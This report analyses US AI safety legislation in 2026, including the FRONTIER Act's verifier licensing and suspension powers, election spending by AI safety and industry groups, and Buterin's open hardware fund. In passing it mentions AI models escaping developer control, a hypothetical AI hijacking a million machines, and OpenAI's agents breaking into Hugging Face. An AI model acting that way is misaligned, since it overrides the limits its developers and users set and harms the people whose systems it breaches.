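Compulsory insurance would help with harms that insurers can cover, since a careless company would pay a higher premium. It would not cover $5 trillion in harm. American law caps liability for a nuclear power accident at roughly $16 billion and leaves anything above that to Congress.

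Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If 200 such accidents happened for every $5 trillion catastrophe, an extra $25 billion for each would cover the expected loss, and the company in the example could pay that once. But courts would have to estimate how close each accident came to a catastrophe, and a company whose model caused a catastrophe without an earlier accident would never have paid the extra damages.

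Making equipment owners pay does not solve the problem of scale either. If an AI hijacked a million machines and caused $5 trillion in damage, each machine's owner would owe $5 million. A hospital whose machines were hijacked would owe damages even though it was also a victim. The proposal makes more sense for smaller harms, where an owner could easily have prevented the break-in by installing an update. It also works when the AI's developer is abroad or unknown, unlike the other forms of liability.

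Liability is therefore better at preventing the accidents that come before a catastrophe than at preventing the catastrophe itself. Buterin seems to have accepted something like this, since he kept the worldwide cut in computing power in reserve in case liability proved too weak.

### What the FRONTIER Act would license

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's topics included workforce training, AI literacy and international standards. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the parts concerning the Commerce Department into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

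The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

- give help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
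- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The figures and much of the wording match SB 53. The harm must come from a single incident, so 20,000 unconnected frauds of $100,000 each would not count, even though they would total $2 billion. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, although Buterin considers armed forces the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

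A developer's duties increase with its size. The money thresholds apply to the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register |
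| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation |

A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model without registering, so registration resembles a licence. But the developer only has to name its owners and contacts and pay a fee, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing. The fine specifically for operating unregistered is $10,000 a day. For a company that spends $1 billion in three years, or about $900,000 a day, the fine would add about 1% to costs. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance.

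The bill requires a real licence only for independent verification organisations, which would work like this:

1. The organisation submits a plan that covers its tests, the qualifications of its staff, and how it will get developers to correct problems.
2. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security grants the licence if the organisation is independent of the AI industry and its plan is adequate.
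3. A very large developer hires the organisation and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
4. At least every six months, the organisation reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the organisation then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
5. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the organisation must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

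Since developers choose their own verifiers, a verifier might be lenient to keep its customers. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turn out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill also weakens the verifier's incentive to be careful. People could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier deliberately approved a dangerous model that destroyed $2 billion in property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the verifier.

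Developers get no such immunity, and the bill preserves state laws that apply to everybody, so victims could probably still sue a developer for negligence. The bill does not make those cases easier to win. Protecting verifiers is practical, since few organisations would take on the work if one mistake could bankrupt them.

Verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Even a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass if its expected benefits were worth $50 billion, because its expected damage is $1 billion. A bad report would not automatically stop a release, and the bill itself does not require developers to follow the verifier's advice, though the Under Secretary could make rules about when corrections are mandatory.

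The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers, after public comment, and would review the framework requirements every year. This process and a spending test that counts all AI development instead of one training run answer part of Buterin's complaint about overfitting. The computing threshold is still a problem because officials could raise it but not lower it, even though the bill requires them to consider gains in training efficiency. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 1047 would have covered DeepSeek-V3.

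### The power to suspend a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

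The developer could demand a Commerce Department hearing where the Secretary must justify the order. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A mistaken or politically motivated order could therefore keep a model offline for six weeks, which is a long time in a competitive market. The bill partly compensates for this by making its procedure the only one that federal officials, including the President, may use to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

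Open-weight models are harder to suspend. A suspension order would cover retrained versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The bill does not ban releasing weights, but it treats a release as a substantial modification, which requires the developer to publish a new risk assessment.

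### The fight over state law

The June draft would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", meaning that states could no longer go beyond the federal minimum.

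The July bill would restrict state law on fewer subjects than the June version. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, but they could still protect children, regulate the people who use AI, and set rules for their own agencies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The July text gives no end date for the restriction, so it could be permanent.

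The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gave the new version qualified approval in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but she also wanted further improvements.

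### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the draft required outside evaluators to assess developers, but let the evaluators certify themselves instead of obtaining a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for the evaluators or defined what makes a model safe, so only Congress could have tightened the rules.

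The greatest difference was in how the government could stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would have overridden much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act, and would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law.

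There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, since an official could use an emergency power to punish a company the government dislikes. Hashim thought Anthropic was protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. But a court could review an order soon after it takes effect, which would protect the company without leaving a dangerous model running while lawyers argue. Hashim also thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

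### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the committee to debate and amend it in September and, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, to add rules on containing models. In late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senate negotiations had stalled. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

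Some Republican interest remained. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

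- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verifiers. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, although the two are still talking.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would license models, so a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced one.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and would let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow.

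None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Licensing and developer liability, which had disappeared from the compromises of 2025, are back in separate federal bills. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

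### What advocacy money can be shown to have changed

Donors' money has had its clearest effect on the texts of bills. Groups supported by effective-altruist funders helped write SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security Action California then co-sponsored SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53. This evidence of influence is stronger than any from the 2023 licensing debate because anyone can compare the wording. However, it does not show what would have happened without the grants. Wiener might have found other allies, and Newsom's experts also shaped the law that finally passed.

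Advocates probably also influenced the federal bill between June and July. According to Capitol Releases, its sponsors said they had narrowed its effect on state law during seven weeks of feedback, and Purser also credited the discussions for the improvement. But many different groups, including child safety and civil rights campaigners, had objected to the June draft, and the sponsors' account does not connect any change to a donor.

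The tougher bills of December are harder to credit to donors. In the intervening months, AI agents had broken into outside systems, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had gone viral, and Democrats had won control of Congress. Any of these could have made legislators bolder. The groups' earlier work may still have mattered, because it gave legislators detailed proposals to use once they wanted to act.

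There is less evidence that the money changed what AI companies do. SB 53 made their safety frameworks binding, but most of the largest companies already had them. Outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026, may now happen without an act of Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

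## AI safety money in the 2026 US midterm elections

Whether Congress passes any of these bills depends on who sits in it. Before the elections of 3 November 2026, donors who want stronger AI rules spent heavily on advertising, largely to support politicians whom the AI industry might otherwise have defeated one by one. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October.

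### Why charities cannot pay for elections

American charities may not support or oppose candidates, and they may lobby for or against bills only within limits. Under the formula that many charities choose, a charity can spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity reaches that cap with a budget of $17 million, so FLI, which spent $46.2 million in 2025, can spend no more on lobbying than a charity of that size. Private foundations such as Good Ventures face penalty taxes on both election spending and lobbying.

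Election money comes from individuals, companies and political committees. A person could give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 per election in 2026. Anyone who wants to spend more can give to a super PAC, a committee that may raise unlimited sums and advertise for or against candidates but may not give them money or plan the advertising with them. According to Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, companies can do the same because the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision allowed direct corporate spending on federal elections.

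Super PACs must name their donors, but social welfare nonprofits, known as 501(c)(4)s, usually don't have to. These nonprofits can lobby without limit and do some campaigning, as long as campaigning is not their main activity. Gifts to either are not tax-deductible, so they cost donors more than equal gifts to charity. Foreigners living abroad, such as Jaan Tallinn, may not pay for American election advertising.

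### Who paid

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political network, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national framework that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. These four donors gave $75 million of the $75.5 million it had raised by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

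Public First was formed some months later to counter Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, is linked to three super PACs, one for each party and one for both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had given $20 million of the $80 million.

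Headlines about a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI are only partly right. Anthropic's gift made up a quarter of what Public First Action had raised, and Anthropic barred the group from spending it on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). That condition matters less than it seems, because a nonprofit that receives $20 million for policy education can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

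Anthropic's staff also gave $3.15 million directly, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a spending tracker by the writer Molly White. That includes $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and $400,000 from the safety researcher Jan Leike. About two-thirds of the $12.9 million in listed donations came from Public First Action, whose donors are unknown unless they choose to identify themselves.

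Some of the safety donors have ties to effective altruism. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, is active in the movement's New York community. Aryan Bhatt works at Redwood Research, which has received large grants from Coefficient. Anthropic has financial and personal links to Coefficient, which Politico described in 2023. These records show no link between such funders and Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers that had raised $11.7 million. White's tracker also doesn't list Coefficient, Longview or the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors, but this is weak evidence that they gave nothing, because Public First Action is secretive about its donors. Leading the Future's main donors, such as Andreessen, are on the opposing side of the debate over AI regulation.

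### Checking the totals

The figures below come from White's tracker and cover the super PACs only.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $12.9 million | $80.8 million |
| Spent on candidates | $23.3 million | $37.3 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's race | $13.2 million for him | $8.2 million against him |

Both fundraising figures need correcting. Citation Needed appears to count a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future to Think Big, its Democratic arm, as new money. Without it, the network raised about $76 million. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported $140 million, which probably includes pledges. Brockman, for example, cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. Public First's super PACs, on the other hand, spent $10.4 million more than their listed donations.

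Public First reports spending more than $63 million in total, nearly three times what its super PACs had declared by 22 October. The difference could include issue advertising, state races, grants to allies and spending in the last days of the campaign. Outsiders can't check most of this, because a nonprofit does not have to report all such spending to the Federal Election Commission. Bloomberg's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) put the cost of the whole contest at $110 million. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) cites White's tracker, which found $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

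In May the Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the Federal Election Commission that the industry-backed group Think Big and its Republican counterpart, American Mission, were illegally concealing whom they paid.

### The Bores primary

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. More than two-fifths of it, $21.3 million, went to supporting or opposing Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was seeking a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. The filings show a similar total of about $21.4 million, made up of the $8.16 million against him listed in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) and Public First's $13.2 million.

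Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, used a higher total because other safety groups raised the spending for Bores to $19 million. Bores lost on 23 June to the favourite, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Adding Bloomberg's money to the industry's $8 million makes the two sides almost even, with $19 million spent for Bores and $18 million against him.

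Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Safety donors spent $19 million on the race and gained little, because Bores lost to another ally. Leading the Future also gained little from its $8 million, which helped one supporter of AI regulation defeat another.

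Carson nevertheless told Politico, in an article reproduced by Encode AI, that Public First would welcome another fight because this one had made AI safety a more prominent issue. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed this as spin from a group that had not succeeded.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and finished within a few thousand votes of victory, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin credited a backlash against the attacks. That may be right, but Bores also received millions of dollars in friendly advertising and extensive news coverage in the same months, and polls can't separate these causes. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that when the two networks had spent only $2.55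 million, each already had a poll suggesting its own advertising was working.

### What the results can show

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won, but this is little evidence of whether its advertising worked. If the advertising had no effect and each candidate had an even chance, at least ten would still win about 31% of the time. Many had better than even chances, because both networks often backed favourites. According to a CNBC article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, by July every candidate Public First had supported except Bores had won a primary, as had 25 of Leading the Future's 28.

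A super PAC that backs favourites will have a high win rate whether or not its spending affects the results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already ahead, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. American Mission also backed favourites in Texas, where it spent $1.26 million on two House candidates who won their primaries without the run-off that a close race would have required. *What the first AI elections tell us* (Transformer) identified them as Gober and Steinmann.

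The Democratic wave probably explains most of the losses. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites an Associated Press count in which at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. Public First had spent $6.5 million supporting Republicans, over a quarter of its declared total. Stan cites Fortune's finding that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. If pro-safety and pro-industry Republicans lost alike, their party hurt them more than their position on AI did. Tomorrow Together, a smaller pro-regulation group, won all six of its races, but for the same reason this result is hard to interpret without knowing which party its candidates belonged to and how safe their seats were.

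Voters also disliked AI, particularly the data centres it needs, and they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The polling evidence on whether this decided seats in Congress depends on how the question was asked. In a New York Times/Siena poll cited by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Was this the AI election?*, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. But 56% called them a crucial or major factor in a poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. The first question is the better test of what people had in mind when they voted, because they can easily agree that something matters when a pollster mentions it. Even in the second poll, more voters named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI or data centres.

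Just before the election, Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with Democratic advertising against big technology companies. It cited estimates that campaigns had spent $60 million on such advertising, and said a broader count could be much higher. Tech Oversight campaigns on the subject, so it has reason to stress its importance. Still, campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, which suggests they expected this one to appeal to voters. One advertisement attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for accepting help from an AI super PAC, American Mission, which had spent $509,067 supporting her.

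The economist Steven Levitt (1994) studied the effect of campaign spending by comparing House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so that differences in their talent mattered less. He estimated that an extra $100,000, about $250,000 in today's money, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point. Outside New York, Public First's declared spending averaged about $780,000 a race. By Levitt's estimate, that would gain a candidate roughly one point at most, and probably less, because super PACs pay higher rates than candidates for television time. Few races are close enough for one point to decide them.

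Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) were even more sceptical, concluding from 49 field experiments that campaign contact had no effect, on average, on whom people chose in general elections. Most of the experiments tested visits, calls and letters, so they are less informative about television. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on a party label. Bores's rise fits this pattern. If safety donors want to change who wins, primaries are the better place to spend, but the rival in a primary may hold similar views, as in Manhattan.

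### Protection or escalation

The donors mainly hoped to change what politicians were afraid of, which did not require changing many votes. In 2024 cryptocurrency companies had spent so much against their critics that others kept quiet, and Eliosoff told Curi he did not want AI companies to do the same. This concern was realistic. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a warning that for many Democrats it would be "easier to say nothing". Public First promised to help such politicians if the industry attacked them. Like insurance, the promise could be valuable even in races where nobody had to spend money.

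The industry did retreat. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. It took one large risk, spending $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that members of Congress would now fear the industry less. The tougher bills of December are consistent with that prediction.

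Safety money may deserve only a small part of the credit. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and feared for their jobs. An unpopular industry has good reason to avoid close races even if nobody is spending against it. The revolt at OpenAI also reduced Leading the Future's budget. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate seat after campaigning against AI super PACs. His win suggests that voters themselves protected some politicians.

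The less flattering interpretation is that each side's spending mainly encouraged the other's. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future would not have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. Public First then formed to oppose Leading the Future, and its organisers said that attacks on pro-regulation candidates had brought in new donations, including $20 million in ten days in June. Buterin had warned of similar unintended outcomes in March. But the industry's super PAC came first, which is evidence against blaming advocates' election spending for starting the contest. If Kovacevich is right, the cause was the earlier effort to pass laws, and advocates could have avoided a reaction only by abandoning that effort or making it much less effective.

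Some of the backlash fell on the safety side. When Guardrails Alliance opposed some Democrats, others in the party warned that this could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. Trump's allies had also begun attacking Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism, but those attacks had other causes, including the fight over state laws.

The escalation has slowed so far, at least on the industry's side. Leading the Future spent far less in the autumn than its opponents had expected and finished with just over $20 million left. That is enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores, and the next congressional primaries are little more than a year away.

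## Buterin's fund for open and verifiable hardware and software

Buterin was funding engineering while safety donors were paying for campaign advertisements. On 30 January 2026 he announced on X that he had withdrawn 16,384 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. He said he would spend it over the next few years on an open-source, secure and verifiable "full stack" of hardware and software, meaning every layer from the chip to the application. The plan covers chips, operating systems, messaging, finance, governance, and tools for personal and public health.

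Buterin took on these projects with his own money because the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the blockchain's development, was entering what he called a period of "mild austerity". In other years the foundation might have run such projects itself.

The ether was worth about $45 million that day, or roughly $2,750 a coin. By 26 November the price had fallen to $1,699, according to Basis Desk's *Vitalik Buterin Details Open-Source Chip Design Stack* (2026). The same 16,384 coins were then worth $27.8 million, so the fund's size in dollars depends on when Buterin sells them.

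Buterin had explained the idea in a September 2025 essay, *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability*. "Open" means that anyone may read, use and change a design. "Verifiable" means that people can check whether a product matches its design, since a published design doesn't help a phone's owner much if the factory built something else. Buterin argued that health, money, private conversation and government now depend on computers, so anyone who can secretly tamper with the computers gains power over all of these areas. He accepted that open, verifiable machines will often be slower or more expensive than closed ones, and wanted to start with uses where security matters more than speed.

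### A secure device, layer by layer

An engineer at an electricity company might carry a pocket device for approving commands to the grid. When she presses a button, the device signs the command with a secret key it stores. Substation equipment accepts only signed commands, so an attacker who wants to cause a blackout has to steal the key or get the device to sign a command she didn't approve.

The argument for working on the whole stack is that an attacker needs only one layer to fail, whether it is the chip, the firmware, the operating system or the application. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is then 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. A perfect application would reduce this only to 27%, because the other three layers would be as weak as before.

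Someone at the factory could add circuits to a chip that are not in its design. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer who builds open security devices, describes one example on his blog (bunnie studios, *Archive for the ‘open source’ Category*), a hidden block of memory that switches on only when a program sends it the right sequence of numbers. If the sequence were two 32-bit numbers, a tester trying 100 million combinations a second would need almost 6,000 years to try them all. Measuring the chip's power consumption would not reveal the memory either, because ordinary chips already differ from each other by more than the power the memory would use.

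An inspector who has a chip's published design at least knows what the chip should contain. Chip designers write a circuit in a language such as Verilog. Software converts it into a list of logic gates and then into a map of every gate and wire, which the factory uses to make the masks for printing the chip. In November 2026 Buterin took a small multiplying circuit through these steps using free software, according to Basis Desk's AI-written summary of his essay. But a design can change at any step, and the last steps happen in a factory that the chip's owner cannot enter.

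Huang proposes inspecting the inside of the finished chip with infrared light. bunnie studios' *Name that Ware, January 2023* (2023) explains that silicon is as transparent as glass at a wavelength of about 1,300 nanometres. A bright enough infrared lamp can therefore light up the circuits through the back of the chip. The smallest detail that a microscope can separate is roughly the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With light of 1,000 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 0.5, that is one micrometre. Infrared inspection can therefore rule out large additions such as 64 kilobytes of hidden memory, which would cover a square more than 200 micrometres wide on a chip made with a 22-nanometre process. It cannot rule out small, clever changes such as a single altered logic gate, which would be less than a micrometre across.

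**Firmware** is the code that starts the device. An attacker who replaces it controls everything that loads afterwards, and reinstalling the operating system does not help. The usual protection is a root of trust, a small circuit that checks the maker's signature on the firmware before letting it run. Open firmware with a reproducible build process adds a second check. Anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file, so outsiders can confirm that the maker's file was built from the published code. Neither check helps if the published code has a flaw that nobody has noticed, and an attacker who steals the maker's signing key can get past the root of trust.

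An operating system's core, the kernel, keeps programs out of each other's memory. The developers of seL4, a small kernel, formally verified it against a precise specification. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those no tester thought to try. Gernot Heiser, one of the project's leaders, writes on his blog, microkerneldude, that the proof rules out takeovers through malformed inputs or injected code. The proof initially assumed that the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, worked correctly, so a faulty or sabotaged compiler could have reintroduced a vulnerability. The team later extended the proof to the machine instructions.

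The proof assumes that the chip works as its manual says, and it leaves out timing. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks in which one program infers another's secrets by measuring how long the processor takes, without breaking any rule in such a specification.

Cost used to be the main reason so few systems had proofs like this. The seL4 kernel has about 9,000 lines of code, and its developers estimated that building and proving it cost up to $400 a line. At that rate, the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would cost $16 billion. AI models can now write much of this kind of proof, so the old figure is probably far too high. But somebody still has to decide what the specification should say, which is much harder for a sprawling system than for a small one.

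**The application** might show "test breaker 12" on the screen while the device signs "open breaker 12". A proven kernel can stop a messaging program from reading the key, but it cannot detect that the signing program is signing the wrong thing. Open code lets reviewers find such errors if they look. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in OpenSSL for two years, even though anyone could read the encryption software's code. Even if all four layers work perfectly, a caller who imitates the engineer's boss and persuades her to approve the command will still cause a blackout.

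Huang's Betrusted project has produced a device much like hers. The project aims for the smallest set of features that can keep a person's secrets, with every layer open to inspection. Its first product, Precursor, uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can configure after buying it. This avoids part of the factory problem, because a saboteur at the factory cannot know in advance where the key will be. In bunnie studios' *Archive for the ‘betrusted’ Category*, Huang wrote in 2024 that he used a Precursor every day for his own passwords and login codes, but that it was expensive because FPGAs are. His newer Baochip-1x is an ordinary chip with fixed circuits, which he calls "mostly-open" in bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*.

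### What the money has produced

Buterin has published no list of grants from the fund, and no device, program or user count can be traced to it. His announcement named several projects to show what he had in mind, including Vensa, a philanthropic organisation that wants to make open chips practical for security-critical uses, and Ucritter, whose recent versions include cryptography for protecting personal data. *Vitalik Buterin Withdraws $45M In ETH To Fund Open-Source Infrastructure Projects* reported that the fund would back Vensa, but Buterin had cited it only as an example. He also mentioned his gifts to encrypted messaging apps. The best known, 128 ether each to Session and SimpleX Chat, date from November 2025, before the fund existed.

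Vensa's most visible work is supporting chip-design workshops in Singapore, which Open Silicon SG began running in September 2026. Participants design a small circuit on a laptop and can send it to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many designs on one chip. The deadline for the current batch is 7 December, and the organisers expect the chips back around June 2027, 17 months after Buterin's announcement. No public evidence shows that his ether pays for the workshops, and a beginner's first circuit is far simpler than a chip that could protect a power grid.

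Baochip-1x is much closer to that, but no record connects it to the fund either. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) still gives its own grants in related fields, including one for a workshop on highly reliable cryptographic software. These grants are separate from Buterin's money.

After ten months, it is too early to call the fund a failure. OpenTitan, an open design for a root of trust, began in 2019 and took more than five years to reach commercial production, even with Google's backing. The lack of a public list of recipients and amounts is harder to excuse. Buterin asks chipmakers to let outsiders check their work, and he could publish such a list with almost no effort.

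### Why good tools may not spread

Most buyers have no reason to look for an open chip. Posch (2026) writes in *Baochip-1x* that for most people a chip from their favourite or cheapest supplier is "more than good enough". Phones already come with closed security chips at no visible extra cost. Buyers also cannot see whether one device is harder to break into than another, so a manufacturer that spends more on security has trouble charging for it.

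Manufacturing used to be an even greater obstacle. Designers need technical data from the factory to turn a circuit into a layout, and Raspberry Pi Official Magazine explained that factories treated these data as secret. Customers had to sign confidentiality agreements that prevented them from publishing a complete design. In 2020, Google and the chip manufacturer SkyWater publicly released the data for a 130-nanometre process.

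Small batches of chips have since become cheap, though the supply is fragile. Efabless, the main company making them for open designs, shut down in early 2025. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* describes a replacement that charged $7,000 for 1,000 chips, or $7 each, and by August 2026 COSCUP's *wafer.space* (2026) advertised a price of $2.50. These prices are for old manufacturing processes, which are adequate for a chip that stores keys and signs messages but not for a fast phone or a data centre.

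The business model is harder to fix. Suppose a company spends $10 million designing a secure chip that costs $2 to make, and expects to sell a million. It has to charge $12 to break even. If the design is open, a rival can copy it and charge $3. Openness also concerns investors. Most startups in the field hope a larger company will buy them, and openness makes it harder to negotiate a high price, according to bunnie studios' *Towards a More Open Secure Element Chip*. Huang avoided the cost of a separate production run for Baochip-1x by adding his open processor to a chip that another company was already developing, but few engineers will find a company whose chip they can share.

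Buterin expected something like this in 2023, when he wrote that maximising profit would not automatically lead to the right technologies. Somebody also has to fix flaws for as long as people keep the device. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) describes how the team behind libp2p, networking software that several Ethereum programs depend on, had to appeal for help as its money ran out. A new secure messenger will probably have the same trouble, since even a tool that a wealthy industry relies on did.

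Buterin said he was looking into longer-term funding from staking, which means locking up ether to help run the network in return for a yield. At 3% a year, 16,384 ether would earn about 490 ether, worth some $835,000 at the November price. That might employ four or five engineers indefinitely, which is useful for maintenance but far too little to develop a modern chip.

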